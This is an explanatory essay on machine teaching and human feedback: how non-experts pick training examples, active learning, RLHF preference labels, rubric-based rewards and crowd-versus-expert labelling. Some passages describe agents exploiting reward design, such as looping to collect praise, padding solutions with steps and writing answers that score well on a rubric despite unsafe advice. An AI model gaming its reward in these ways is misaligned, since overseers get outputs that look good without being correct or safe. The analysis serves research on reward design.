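People who lack knowledge of the learner can choose poor examples even when they know exactly what they want to teach. In *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2020) asked 100 crowdworkers, standing in for end users, to train a phone to recognise three objects of their own choice, such as three spice jars. The workers could easily label their own objects. Each took 30 photos of every object, tested the trained model with 15 new photos, and then repeated the process. The workers were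 told to aim for a model that would work "anywhere, anytime, for anyone", and were offered a bonus if it passed a robustness test.

Most of the crowdworkers saw the need for variety. In the first round, 77 varied their photos in some way, but only 11 varied all of the following: the object's size in the picture, the viewpoint, the location and the lighting. Of the 23 who varied nothing, five explained that they had aimed for consistency, or as one put it, "Keeping the pictures the same." Although consistency might help a human pupil, a program that has been trained on photos of a jar from only one angle has little basis for recognising it from another.

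Consistency does matter in other ways, since training photos should resemble the ones the program will be given later and each object should be photographed in a similar way. Yet 47 people varied their photos for some objects but not others, which can teach the program the wrong distinction. If only the curry jar appears in front of a black stove, the program may learn to associate the stove with curry. One participant suspected a mistake of this kind because the stove resembled the black cap of the cumin jar.

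Other choices also drew on how people understand objects. Almost everyone included the product's label, which was sensible because labels often differ most between similar jars, but many assumed that the program would read the text. Four people also photographed the contents, such as cinnamon powder. This gave the program two very different images under one name, although a person would recognize both the jar and the powder as cinnamon.

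Participants' tests were easier than their training. Thirty people varied nothing in their test photos, so they never found out whether the model worked under other conditions. When Hong and colleagues asked what they would do differently in a second round, 22 said they would change nothing. Their models had an average F1 of 0.98 on their own tests, which gave them little reason to change. Across all participants, the average F1 was 0.75 in both rounds. The only significant change in how they took photos was that fewer people varied the background in the second round.

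Some people may have learned despite the flat average, because each person tested on their own photos and a better model could have been given harder ones. The crowdworkers also had only two attempts and no use for the finished recogniser. With more practice and a personal interest, people can do better. Amershi and colleagues describe a course in which students training gesture-controlled musical instruments learned to spot noise in their training data and to give clearer examples.

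An interest in the result is not enough, however. For *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models*, Yang, Suh and colleagues (2018) interviewed 14 people who were building models for their own purposes without a degree in machine learning, statistics, mathematics or artificial intelligence. They also interviewed ten consultants whom some of these people had hired, and surveyed 98 more self-taught model builders. Almost all the self-taught builders judged success only by the percentage of correct predictions. Some put their models to use as soon as this figure looked good, unaware of likely problems.

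A model can have high accuracy and still be useless. If 3% of a factory's machines fail in a given month, a program that always predicts "no failure" is right 97% of the time but never gives a warning. Measuring recall would reveal the problem, because the program finds none of the failures.

When performance stalled, the only remedy most of the self-taught builders had was to add more data. None had ever removed or simplified a feature, and none mentioned overfitting. The consultants started with a simple model and changed one part at a time, so they would know which change had caused a failure. They checked the quality of the data before training and watched the model for weeks after deployment. Programming skill did not explain the difference, since most of the self-taught builders were trained software engineers.

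These findings come from people's own accounts, so they don't show how often the habits caused harm. A narrow test is also appropriate for some purposes. One developer in the study had trained a program to recognise noises at home, such as the end of a microwave cycle. He needed it to work only in his own home, and it did not work elsewhere. A test set from his kitchen would have been a good guide for him, though not for a product. Hong and colleagues' participants needed a broader test because their instructions asked for a model that worked for anyone.

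### When the learner asks the questions

If people choose examples badly, the program can choose them instead. In active learning, an algorithm selects unlabelled items, often those with the least certain predictions, and a person labels them. Active learning can reach a given accuracy with fewer labels. It also seems to make knowledge of the learner unnecessary, because the person only has to label the selected items.

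Maya Cakmak, a robotics researcher, studied people teaching new concepts to a robot by example. Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues report that the robot's constant questions annoyed the teachers and left them less sure how it was learning. Some said they had "turned their brain off" or lost track of what they were teaching. Guillory and Bilmes reported similar reactions to a film recommendation system.

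Cakmak and colleagues then compared four robots: one that asked questions constantly, one that never asked, and two intermediate designs. In the first intermediate design, the robot asked only under certain conditions, which took into account how good the teacher's examples were. In the second, it waited for the teacher to invite a question. With both designs, the robot learned as fast as it did with constant questioning, and people found the sessions more balanced and less frustrating. Of the two, people preferred the design that let them invite questions. At least for this task, teachers could keep control of the lesson without slowing the robot's learning.

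Active learning is also weaker when the person labelling lacks subject knowledge. Baldridge and Palmer (2009), in *How well does Active Learning Actually Work?*, had two linguists label parts of words in texts in Uspanteko, a Mayan language, and measured progress against the time the linguists spent. The linguist who knew Uspanteko well did best when the program selected the items it was least certain about, and gained little from seeing its suggested labels. The other, who did not know the language well, did best with randomly selected items and suggested labels.

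A plausible reason is that items on which a program is uncertain are often difficult for people too. Someone who knows the subject can label them correctly, while someone who does not may take a long time and still get them wrong. The experiment had only one person in each group, and the two linguists may have differed in other ways, so it cannot establish a general rule. It does show that the most informative item for the program need not be the best one to give a particular person. Wall and colleagues' novices could label uncertain articles because the topic was familiar and they could ask for help, but the same method would need a radiologist for unclear X-rays.

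### Building knowledge of the learner into the interface

Researchers have also tried to help users make good choices while leaving the choices to them. *CueFlik* (Fogarty, Tan and colleagues, 2008) addresses image search, where a few keywords often fail to describe the look someone wants. The user marks images that fit and images that don't, and the program learns the visual concept and ranks the search results by it.

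Fogarty and colleagues compared a display of all the images, ranked by how likely they were to fit the concept, with a display of only the best and worst matches. People who saw only the best and worst matches judged the model's quality faster and trained significantly better models. These extremes quickly show users what the program treats as a match and as its opposite, whereas users have to search for that information in a full ranking.

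*Overview-Based Example Selection in End-User Interactive Concept Learning*, a 2009 follow-up led by Saleema Amershi, tested four displays that summarised the images and offered informative ones to label. The displays led users to better examples than the earlier design and reduced the damage users did by not knowing when to stop training. A year later, Amershi and her collaborators added a history of earlier models and a way to undo labels. Participants used these functions, and one compared working without them to using a keyboard with no backspace key. They took more actions but reached better final models in the same amount of time.

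CueFlik's displays work partly because people can judge many pictures at a glance. A user can see that a group of images has the wrong background without knowing how the program measured it. Nobody can check dozens of contracts or medical answers that quickly, so an overview would have to summarise them, and the summary could leave out the detail that matters.

For other kinds of data, Yang and colleagues proposed "test-driven machine teaching". Before training, the user writes down cases and the answer expected for each one. The tool warns the user if the cases are unbalanced, such as when they all belong to one class, and later shows how the model does on each case. Users only have to provide something they know, which is the result they want, and they have to look at more than a single percentage.

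Starkova and Howley (2026), in *CoAutoML*, built a tool that helps people train machine-learning models and tested it with 16 participants, most of whom had little or no programming experience. Before using it, the participants tried to name the input, output, objective and a suitable measure of success for a machine-learning task, and none named the right measure. The tool's chat assistant, based on OpenAI's language models, then guided them through the steps and turned their test cases into a technical specification. The median time from uploading the data to a first trained model was under ten minutes.

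The tool required at least two test cases, and very few people wrote more. Some also mistook the test cases for training data and worried that the model would have too little to learn from. Two cases are too few for a useful check. Models that predicted students' grades were right 39% of the time on average. A model with that accuracy has about a 63% chance of getting at least one of two cases right, if its errors are independent.

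Participants nevertheless gave a median rating of 6 out of 7 for their ability to do such tasks with the tool on their own, but only 3 for their awareness of how the system made its decisions. Although the assistant had supplied the technical knowledge needed to start training, most participants did not test the result thoroughly. The study had no comparison group, and participants might have tested more carefully with their own data than they did in the assigned scenarios.

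### Prompts and problems for language models

In RLHF, the developers usually make the choices that a machine teacher makes. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and had their algorithm choose the pairs of video clips on which the models' predictions differed most for people to compare. They reported that on some tasks this form of active learning made performance worse than choosing pairs at random. Among the early projects, the main exception to the developers' control is Bai and colleagues' assistant, because crowdworkers chose what to ask it in their own conversations.

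Those crowdworkers could also interact with the weekly updated models, but each update combined many people's labels, so a crowdworker could not trace a change in the model's answers to any particular choice. RLHF raters may learn how the model tends to answer, but they have little chance to learn how their feedback changes it.

The sessions in which Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers come closest to the challenge phase of machine teaching. They looked for weaknesses, saw the response immediately and could try another approach. Specialists do something similar when a developer asks them to write problems that current models can't solve. Developers rarely publish their instructions for this work, so the clearest public example is a test set rather than training data.

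For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan and colleagues collected difficult questions with verifiable answers from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly researchers and people with advanced degrees. The organisers tested each question on several leading language models before sending it to human reviewers. They rejected questions that the models could answer, with some allowance for lucky guesses in multiple choice, and contributors could then try harder ones. They logged more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 of which produced questions that passed this test and went to the reviewers.

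This filter differs from GPQA's, which required questions to be hard for skilled people from other fields. To get past *Humanity's Last Exam*'s filter, a contributor needed subject knowledge and some idea of where current models go wrong. Contributors can pick up much of the latter through repeated attempts, even if they know nothing about how language models learn. That knowledge soon goes out of date, because the next model may fail on different questions.

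| | Machine-teaching expert | RLHF rater | Specialist writing problems that models fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses what to give the model | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Sees the current model's output | Yes | Yes | Usually, or at least whether it failed |
| Explains the error | Yes, with keywords | Usually records only a preference | Often writes a correct solution |
| Sees the effect of retraining | Within the session | Not for their own labels | Not as part of the writing |
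| Tests ordinary cases | Recommended, but only one of six did | Often rates ordinary prompts | No, if the filter rejects what the model can do |

Writing against a model therefore reproduces the challenge phase's search for errors but leaves out most of what the experts did after finding one. Wall and colleagues' experts looked for an explanation, gave it to the program and checked whether the next version improved. They also left some errors alone and switched methods to keep their examples varied. A specialist who submits a problem and moves on to the next cannot tell whether ten similar problems would fix a weakness or only show it again. The filter does not separate important failures from obscure ones, and it also lets through questions that the model answers correctly but whose official answer is wrong.

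Some of this doesn't matter for a test set, which is meant to measure the model, not improve it. In training data, the narrow focus on failures can do harm. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions either in the usual way or while trying to make a model fail. Compared with models trained on ordinary questions, models trained on the second kind usually did better on other sets of questions written to make models fail, but worse on a varied collection of question sets from other sources.

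Kaushik and colleagues worked with crowdworkers and much smaller models than those specialists write for today, so the size of the effect may be different now. Their experiment still gives developers a reason to pay specialists for ordinary questions as well as difficult ones. A physician could contribute a sample of the questions patients ask every week, including those the model already answers well. Developers could train the model on some of these and use the rest to check that training on difficult cases has not made it worse at common ones.

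## What a rating, a correction or a rubric can express

Even when a physician has picked a good case for a model, the form of the feedback limits how much of the physician's judgement reaches the training data. Some systems accept only a number or a choice, while others accept a corrected text, a comment or a list of criteria. Researchers encountered this limit early with simulated agents, whose trainers could only reward or punish but kept trying to convey more.

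### Rewards used as instructions

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, had 18 people teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray, and had to learn by trial and error in which order to use them. Its learning algorithm estimated how much reward would follow each possible action and chose the action with the highest estimate. Participants could drag the mouse up to reward Sophie or down to punish it. They could also click on an object first to show that the reward or punishment was about that object. They earned between $5 and $10, depending on how well Sophie baked on its own afterwards.

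The researchers told the 18 participants that they could not tell Sophie what to do, but 15 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf, before Sophie had done anything useful with it. Eight participants gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object Sophie had last used. Many said in interviews that they were pointing to the object Sophie should use next. The instructions may have encouraged this a little, since they described clicking on an object as a way to tell Sophie "this is what I'm talking about".

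The algorithm ignored which object a person had clicked on and applied every reward to Sophie's last action. If Sophie had just put down the spoon, a reward meant as "now take the bowl" reinforced putting down the spoon. The participants knew how to bake a cake, but the system gave them no way to indicate the next step of a recipe.

Some participants rewarded the empty containers despite having some experience with machine-learning systems. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their experience at 3.7 on average. If all 15 who rewarded the empty containers had been complete novices, the average could not have been higher than 2.

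People adapted as they taught. Many stopped using object rewards because these "did not seem to be working", and most gave general rewards more often once they saw Sophie improve. All but one succeeded in teaching the task. But the adaptation was not ideal for the algorithm, which benefits more from rewards early in training than later.

Thomaz and Breazeal later changed the interface and the algorithm so that people could give guidance as well as rewards, and Amershi and colleagues report that Sophie then learned significantly better. They also describe a study by Kaochar and colleagues in which people taught a simulated drone and could choose between demonstrations, examples of a concept and feedback. Nobody taught by feedback alone, and people generally gave feedback after teaching in another way. A researcher secretly controlled the drone's responses, so the study is evidence of how people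 want to teach, but not of how well a real system could have learned from them.

### When praise keeps an agent from its goal

Sophie's trainers also praised more than they criticised. On average, 69.8% of their rewards were positive, and most people showed this bias in the first quarter of the session, when Sophie was still doing badly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage the robot, or that they gave up on punishment because Sophie did not visibly react to it.

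Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found the same bias in records of 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines in a game gave mostly positive reward.

A child would probably come to no harm from this, but an agent that adds up its expected rewards may learn the wrong thing. Such agents usually value later rewards less than immediate ones, by multiplying each further step by a discount factor between 0 and 1:

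value = r1 + (discount × r2) + (discount² × r3) + ...

Suppose a trainer gives +1 for every step and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent that walks in circles forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., which adds up to 1/(1 - 0.9) = 10. An agent that reaches the goal in three steps collects only 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, because the rewards stop when the task ends. An agent that maximises this sum will therefore avoid the goal. To make reaching the goal the better choice, the trainer would have to raise the reward for the last step from 1 to more than 10, or to more than 100 if the discount factor were 0.99.

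Knox and Stone call such loops "positive circuits" and tested how often real trainers create them. They recruited people through Mechanical Turk to teach a simulated robot to find water on a grid of 30 squares by pressing one key for reward and another for punishment. Each robot used one of five discount factors, from 0 to 1. Robots with higher discount factors succeeded less often, and the difference in success rates between factors of 0 and 1 was statistically significant (p = 0.0006), even with only seven to ten people per group. Of the 42 reward models learned from the trainers, 35 contained at least one positive circuit. At each discount factor, the robots that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of reward to punishment than those that did.

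A machine-learning expert could have avoided the trap by giving -1 for every step. Circling would then be worth -10 and the three-step route to the goal -2.71, so the robot would take the route. The trainers did not know how the robot valued rewards, but some worked out part of the answer. With discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most trainers punished more than they praised. One trainer in the 0.9 group said that only the punishment key had worked.

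The zero point matters here, unlike in RLHF for language models, because the robot collects a reward at every step, so a longer walk earns more. A language model's answer usually gets a single score.

Designers can also change the learning rule to suit the way people praise. With a discount factor of 0, the agent considers only the next reward, so it has no reason to circle to collect later ones. Earlier systems had all discounted human reward heavily, and Knox and Stone's results justify that practice. However, it requires the trainer to approve every move and prevents them from passing on the goal itself.

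Their alternative was to send the robot back to the start whenever it reached the water, so that rewards continued. In the example, both routes are then worth 10, and a little extra praise for finding the water is enough to make reaching it the better choice. With this change, robots with a discount factor of 0.99 learned well, and they learned more than a single route. Of the 19 that had mastered the task, 18 found the water from each of ten squares off the usual path. When the researchers blocked that path, nine of the 19 found another way, compared with one of 14 robots with a factor of 0.9 and none with lower factors.

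Trainers had the same two keys in all these conditions, so the learning rule determined whether key presses conveyed a goal or only a series of moves. The success depended on the world being small enough for the robot to recalculate the value of every square many times a second. When Knox and Stone had the robot concentrate its updates on nearby squares, as it would have to in a larger world, performance fell sharply.

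### What people write when nothing restricts them

Rewards are a narrow form of feedback, and most trainable software accepts only slightly more, letting users mark a prediction as wrong or supply the right one. In *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2007) asked what people would tell a classifier if they could use their own words. They gave 13 students without a computer science background printed emails, each with the folder a program had chosen and an explanation of the choice. The students could write, draw or cross things out to help the program improve.

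Some explanations consisted of a rule, others of keywords or a similar email. The students found the rules easiest to understand. They proposed giving certain words more or less weight, using new features, combining features and even changing the learning algorithm.

Amershi and colleagues put the total at about 500 pieces of feedback. That total seems to include every remark the researchers classified, because 41 expressions of confusion made up 8% of it and 85 signs of understanding another 17%. The amount of usable advice was therefore smaller. In a 2008 follow-up, *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces*, Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues described only some types of the feedback as promising for learning algorithms.

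A user who can only confirm or correct a label cannot tell the program that its reasons were wrong. In one example from the study, the program filed a chatty email under "Personal" and listed "ill" among the keywords behind its choice, apparently from "I'll" without its apostrophe. The folder looks right, so the user would confirm it. If the program then learned from the message, it would associate "ill" more strongly with personal mail. A user who can comment on the reasons can tell the program to ignore the word.

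The students knew English and could spot a silly reason, but they did not know the mailbox owner's goal. The emails came from an employee of the energy company Enron, and the students had learned what belonged in each folder only by looking through 40 sorted messages. People often organize folders in their own way, so some sensible suggestions may have been wrong for this owner. The study was designed to find out what advice people would offer, not whether it made the program more accurate.

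Todd Kulesza and colleagues built a classifier that could use this kind of advice. As Amershi and colleagues describe it, users could ask why a message had gone into one folder rather than another, and see a bar chart of how strongly the program associated a word such as "job" with each topic. If they disagreed, they changed the bars. Most participants made their classifiers significantly more accurate, but all of them had difficulties. They struggled to pick the right words from thousands, and did not understand why changing one word affected messages that seemed unrelated. This richer feedback let them convey more of what they knew about the subject, but required them to know more about how the program learned.

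Some of that knowledge can be taught quickly. In another of Kulesza's studies, people heard a 15-minute explanation of how a music recommender worked. Those who learned more about it while using it were also more satisfied with its recommendations, though satisfaction is weak evidence that their feedback had improved. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning* reports a more direct test, in which the system explained its predictions and users explained their corrections. These users understood the system 52% better than people who used a traditional one, and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently.

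Another option is to give people a limited way to say which errors they most want to avoid. ManiMatrix, a tool by Kapoor and colleagues that Amershi and colleagues also review, shows users how often a classifier confuses each pair of categories and lets them ask for fewer errors of a particular kind. Someone who would rather see ten junk emails than lose one real message can express that preference directly, which they could not do by labelling or correcting messages one at a time.

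### The information in a preference label

Most RLHF labellers can express less than the email users. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only if both choices were equally likely beforehand. If the reward model already gives answer A a 95% chance of winning, a label adds about 0.29 bits on average, because it usually confirms what the model predicted.

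Ranking more than two answers at once, as InstructGPT's labellers did, gives less information than the same number of independent pairwise comparisons could. Nine answers form 36 pairs but can be ordered in only 362,880 ways, so a ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, or about half a bit per pair. Many of the comparisons follow from others. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is also better than C.

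A choice between two answers provides at most one bit of information, even from a rater who never errs, but subject knowledge brings raters closer to that limit. Suppose two answers to a medical question are equally likely to be the better one. A general rater who picks the better answer 70% of the time provides about 0.12 bits about which one it is, and a physician who is right 90% of the time provides about 0.53, more than four times as much.

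If a developer collects only choices, specialists can therefore be poor value. For the price of one physician's label, the developer can buy twelve labels from general raters, each on a different pair, which together carry about 1.4 bits. This assumes that physicians and general raters spend the same time on each pair and that the general raters' errors are random. If most general raters share a mistaken belief, buying more of their labels will only strengthen that error in the reward model.

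A physician's choice between two answers does not record the reasons for it. Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether they can also take ibuprofen for back pain. Answer A warns that the combination can cause bleeding. It is also longer and more polite than answer B, which has no warning. The physician chooses A because of the warning, but the reward model receives only the choice, which length or politeness would explain equally well.

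Many labels on varied pairs can eventually separate these explanations, since some pairs will contain a short answer with a warning and a long one without, but a single comment could have done so at once. A preference label also cannot record that both answers are dangerous. If neither has the warning, the physician still has to choose one, and the developers train the model towards that answer.

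### Edits, critiques and judgements of steps

Developers can also collect feedback other than a choice. The table compares other forms of feedback on the warfarin question, except for step labels, which apply to a worked solution.

| Form of feedback | What the person provides | How it can enter training | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | A corrected answer, with the warning added | As an answer to imitate, and as the winner of a pair with the original | Why the person made the change, and where else it applies |
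| Critique | A comment, such as "no warning about bleeding" | Someone, or a model, revises the answer to meet the comment | How serious the fault is compared with others |
| Step labels | A judgement of each step in a solution | As training data for a reward model that scores steps | Whether a correct step was also useful |
| Rubric | Criteria with weights, written for the question | A grader checks each answer against the criteria and adds up the points | Anything that the criteria do not mention |

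An edit shows where the fault in an answer lies. If a physician adds one sentence and leaves the rest alone, the two versions differ only in that sentence, so length and politeness cannot explain much of the preference for the edited version. But the person must be able to write a better answer, not only recognise one. An edit can also mix several motives. If the physician adds a warning and tidies the grammar, training on the edit will reward both changes.

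Critiques come closest to what Stumpf's students wrote, and they share its weakness. A learning algorithm cannot use a written comment directly, so something has to turn it into a revised answer or a score. A language model can do this far better than the email classifiers of 2007 could have, but it may misread the comment, and the physician will not find out unless someone shows them the revision.

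Step labels suit long solutions in mathematics or programming, where one early error can invalidate everything after it. If a ten-step solution fails, a single verdict shows only that something went wrong. A mathematician who marks the first faulty step picks out one of ten possible locations, which provides up to 3.3 bits of information. The mathematician has to follow the argument closely, so step labels use subject knowledge that a choice between two final answers may not need.

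How developers combine step labels matters as much as it did for Knox and Stone's robots. If they give +1 for each correct step and add up the points, a correct ten-step solution scores 10 and an equally correct three-step solution scores 3. This rewards the model for padding its work with true but useless steps. Multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step is correct removes that incentive but favours shorter solutions. If every step is 95% likely to be right, three steps score 0.86 and ten score 0.60. Under either rule, a mathematician who labels steps honestly may unknowingly teach the model to prefer solutions of a certain length.

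### How a rubric becomes a reward

With a rubric, the physician writes down the reasons before seeing how a model answers. For the warfarin question, a short rubric might have four criteria. The table applies them to three answers. Answer A gives a clear warning, B calls the combination safe, and C does both.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that taking both raises the risk of bleeding | +5 | Yes | No | Yes |
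| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist first | +3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | +2 | No | No | Yes |
| Calls the combination safe | -6 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Total | | 8 | -3 | 4 |

To make rubrics of different lengths comparable, a developer can divide each total by the highest possible one, which here is 10:

score = sum of the weights of the criteria met/sum of the positive weights

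The grader that checks each criterion in a rubric is usually another language model, because training requires scores for a great many answers. The resulting score replaces the reward model's score in step 6 of the RLHF pipeline. In one common method, the model being trained writes several answers to the same question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If answers A, B and C score 0.8, -0.3 and 0.4, the average is 0.3, so training favours A strongly and C slightly.

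That slight push towards C is a problem because C tells a patient that a dangerous combination is safe. A weighted sum lets good points make up for a harmful one, which a physician would probably not accept. To work as a veto, the last criterion must subtract at least as much as all the positive criteria together can add. With a weight of -10, answer C would total 0. Whoever sets the weights therefore needs some knowledge of how training uses the score, as well as medical knowledge.

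If every criterion in a rubric has a positive weight, adding a sentence can never lower the score, so a model scores best by mentioning everything that might be on the list. This resembles the robot trainers' bias towards praise. Negative criteria help, but the physician writing them has to foresee what a model might get wrong. Physicians know the mistakes that patients and colleagues make, and a language model may make different ones.

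HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health answers, uses physicians' rubrics. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of medical language models, reports that these physicians worked across 60 countries and that the test contains 5,000 conversations, organised by seven themes and five aspects of answer quality. A harder subset of 1,000 conversations makes weaknesses easier to find. The survey reports that leading models doubled their average scores within a year, but that performance still fell by a third in the worst case. Models remained unreliable in emergencies and in asking for missing information.

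The worst-case figure matters because each patient receives a single answer, which may be worse than the average. It also illustrates an advantage of rubrics over preference labels, which show only that one model's answer was better than another's. Criteria written for an emergency can show that neither model told the patient to seek help. However, HealthBench is a test, and its results do not establish that training on physicians' rubrics produces a better model than training on their choices between answers.

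An automatic grader also needs to be checked against physicians on each criterion. Suppose 5% of answers call a dangerous combination safe and the grader misses all of them. It will still agree with a careful physician on 95% of answers, but its kappa for that criterion will be 0. In the warfarin example, an error on this criterion changes the score by 0.6, three times as much as an error about the signs of bleeding. Physicians may also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, which limits how closely any grader can match them.

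### Omitted criteria and answers written to the list

Even a perfect grader cannot deduct points for a fault that the rubric leaves out. A fourth answer, D, might meet all three positive criteria and avoid calling the combination safe, but then tell the patient to stop taking warfarin so that they can take ibuprofen. Stopping a blood thinner without medical advice can lead to a dangerous clot, but the rubric has no criterion about it, so D would score 1.0 and beat the safer answer A.

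Physicians who compared A and D directly would probably notice the advice and choose A. This is an advantage of preference labels over the rubric, since a person who reads the whole answer can react to a fault that nobody predicted. However, a label does not record the reason for the choice, whereas the rubric records the reasons its writer thought of. Collecting some direct comparisons from physicians alongside the rubric scores would help reveal what the criteria miss.

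Omissions from a rubric are more serious in training than in a test, because reinforcement learning searches for answers that score well, while a test only scores the answers a model happens to give. If unsafe advice sometimes accompanies the high-scoring parts of an answer, training can make both more common. A model may also learn to raise its score by inserting standard warnings wherever a rubric is likely to reward them, even when a patient needs a short answer and the warnings make the advice less useful.

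After seeing answer D, a physician can repair the warfarin rubric by adding a negative criterion, which restores the loop of interactive machine learning. If physicians never revise a rubric, the model's later answers may earn undeserved credit because of gaps that its earlier answers did not reveal.

Language models can draft rubrics far more cheaply than physicians can. For routine questions the drafts may be good enough, since a model that has read medical textbooks can list the usual warnings. But a model may leave out of its rubric the same things it leaves out of its answers, and those omissions would then not lower the score. Having physicians review the drafts would cost less than having them write the rubrics, but they would have to notice what is missing from a plausible list, which is probably harder than recognising a wrong item on it. Omissions would be easier to find if the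 physicians wrote down the most important criteria before seeing the draft.

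## Telling a correct answer from a convincing one

Editing an answer, choosing the better of two and spotting a gap in a rubric all require a person to tell whether a statement is true. Subject knowledge should help most here. A physician can check advice about warfarin against what she knows about the drug. A general rater has to take the time to look the advice up or else rely on surface cues, such as length, fluency or a confident tone. These cues can sway a judgement without making an answer correct.

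People who know a subject usually write about it more fluently than people who don't, so a rater who prefers the fluent answer will often be right. The link between fluency and knowledge weakens when developers train a model on such preferences, because the model can learn the fluent style without the knowledge. Asking several raters and taking the majority view is the usual remedy for unreliable raters, but it helps less when they rely on the same surface cue, because they may all make the same mistakes.

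### What voting can fix

Suppose five raters judge which of two answers is correct. Each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so one rater's mistake on an item does not make another's more likely. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are:

P(majority right) = 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

The 10 is the number of ways to pick three raters out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to pick four. Voting raises the accuracy from 60% to 68%. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers the accuracy to 32%.

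| Accuracy of each rater | Majority of five | Majority of eleven |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 25% |
| 60% | 68% | 75% |
| 70% | 84% | 92% |

Matching a domain expert who is right 85% of the time takes a majority vote of 27 independent raters if each is right 60% of the time, but only seven if each is right 70% of the time. If one expert label costs as much as twelve from general raters, the expert is cheaper in the first case but not the second. If raters are right only 40% of the time, no number of them will match her. A developer therefore needs to know how accurate general raters are on each kind of question, since an average over easy and hard questions would hide the cases where voting reduces accuracy.

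The figures in the table hold only if raters make errors independently. Suppose that on 30% of the items the wrong answer sounds more confident and every rater chooses it, while on the rest each rater is right six times out of seven. Each rater is still right 60% of the time overall, and a majority of five is still right 68% of the time, so a developer who tried five raters would notice nothing unusual. But a majority of 27 would be right only 70% of the time instead of 85%, because extra votes cannot help on items that everyone gets wrong.

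Shared errors also make a unanimous vote weaker evidence that a label is correct. If errors are independent, five raters who all agree are right 88% of the time. In the example with the shared error, they are right only 52% of the time, yet the developer would probably treat their unanimous labels as the most reliable.

### Tasks on which crowds kept up with experts

Crowdworkers do well on many tasks. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) gave workers on Mechanical Turk five language tasks that experts had already labelled. The tasks were to recognise emotions in a text, rate how similar two words are, decide whether one statement follows from another, put events in order and identify which sense of a word a sentence uses. The workers' labels agreed closely with the experts' on all five. On the emotion task, a program trained on the workers' labels could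 do as well as one trained on the experts'.

Anyone who reads English well has most of the subject knowledge needed for these tasks. The experts' advantage was probably a better grasp of the labelling instructions, and a short task description can give others much of that understanding.

The more recent *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) tests crowdworkers on a harder judgement. Labellers had to decide whether comments from the TikTok accounts of German political parties were hostile to immigrants, which meant distinguishing hostility towards people from criticism of immigration policy. Six crowdworkers proficient in German labelled 5,000 comments, and at least three of them labelled each of the 1,200 comments in the test set.

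A domain expert then labelled 120 of those test comments without seeing the workers' answers. The expert matched the crowd majority on 88.3% of them (kappa 0.73), and on 96.3% of those where the workers were unanimous. The higher agreement on unanimous comments would be expected if the workers' errors were mostly independent. The expert also agreed with individual workers more (mean kappa 0.65) than the workers agreed with one another (0.47). This would make sense if the workers shared a standard but departed from it in different ways, because someone who departed from it less would tend to agree more with each of them.

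The 88.3% figure is based on only 120 comments, so its margin of error is about six percentage points. A single expert may also share a blind spot with the crowd, and sometimes there is no correct answer to whether a comment is hostile. Still, the result gives a developer little reason to pay specialists for every label on a task like this one.

The workers agreed much less in an early pilot with a single overall question, where their kappa was only 0.175. Hakimi and colleagues then asked separately whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. Agreement beyond chance rose to between 0.43 and 0.49, although on a different statistic, so the size of the gain is approximate. Poor understanding of the labelling instructions had limited agreement, and the new questions addressed this without teaching the workers anything about migration.

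Language models may now label as well as crowdworkers on tasks where crowdworkers match experts. Hakimi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 answer the same two questions for almost 26,000 comments, at a cost of $28. Small classifiers trained on its labels did better on the crowd-labelled test set than classifiers trained on 3,800 of the workers' labels, which had cost $316. The researchers concluded that people remain essential for evaluating such systems, but perhaps not for labelling the training data.

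### Professional translators and the crowd

Crowdworkers did worse on translation, although it looks like another everyday language task. In 2018, Hassan and colleagues used the judgements of bilingual crowdworkers to claim that a system translating Chinese news into English had reached human quality. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) repeated the evaluation with professional translators and with bilingual people with no training in translation. It also cites an earlier project covering 11 languages, in which crowdworkers gave machine translations higher marks than professionals did and corrected very little when asked to edit them.

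Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) made the cleanest comparison of crowdworkers and professional translators in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. Both groups marked the same human and machine translations from a 2020 competition on a scale from 0 to 6. The translations covered about 1,400 segments (roughly sentences) of English news translated into German and 2,000 segments of Chinese news translated into English. Each group judged ten versions per language pair, and the table shows some of their average marks.

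| Translation | Crowdworkers (rank) | Professionals (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, first human version | 5.09 (2) | 4.34 (1) |
| Chinese to English, second human version | 5.03 (7) | 4.29 (2) |
| Chinese to English, the machine system THUNLP | 5.11 (1) | 3.98 (7) |
| English to German, human paraphrase | 5.04 (5) | 4.32 (3) |
| English to German, best machine system | 5.11 (3) | 3.95 (4) |

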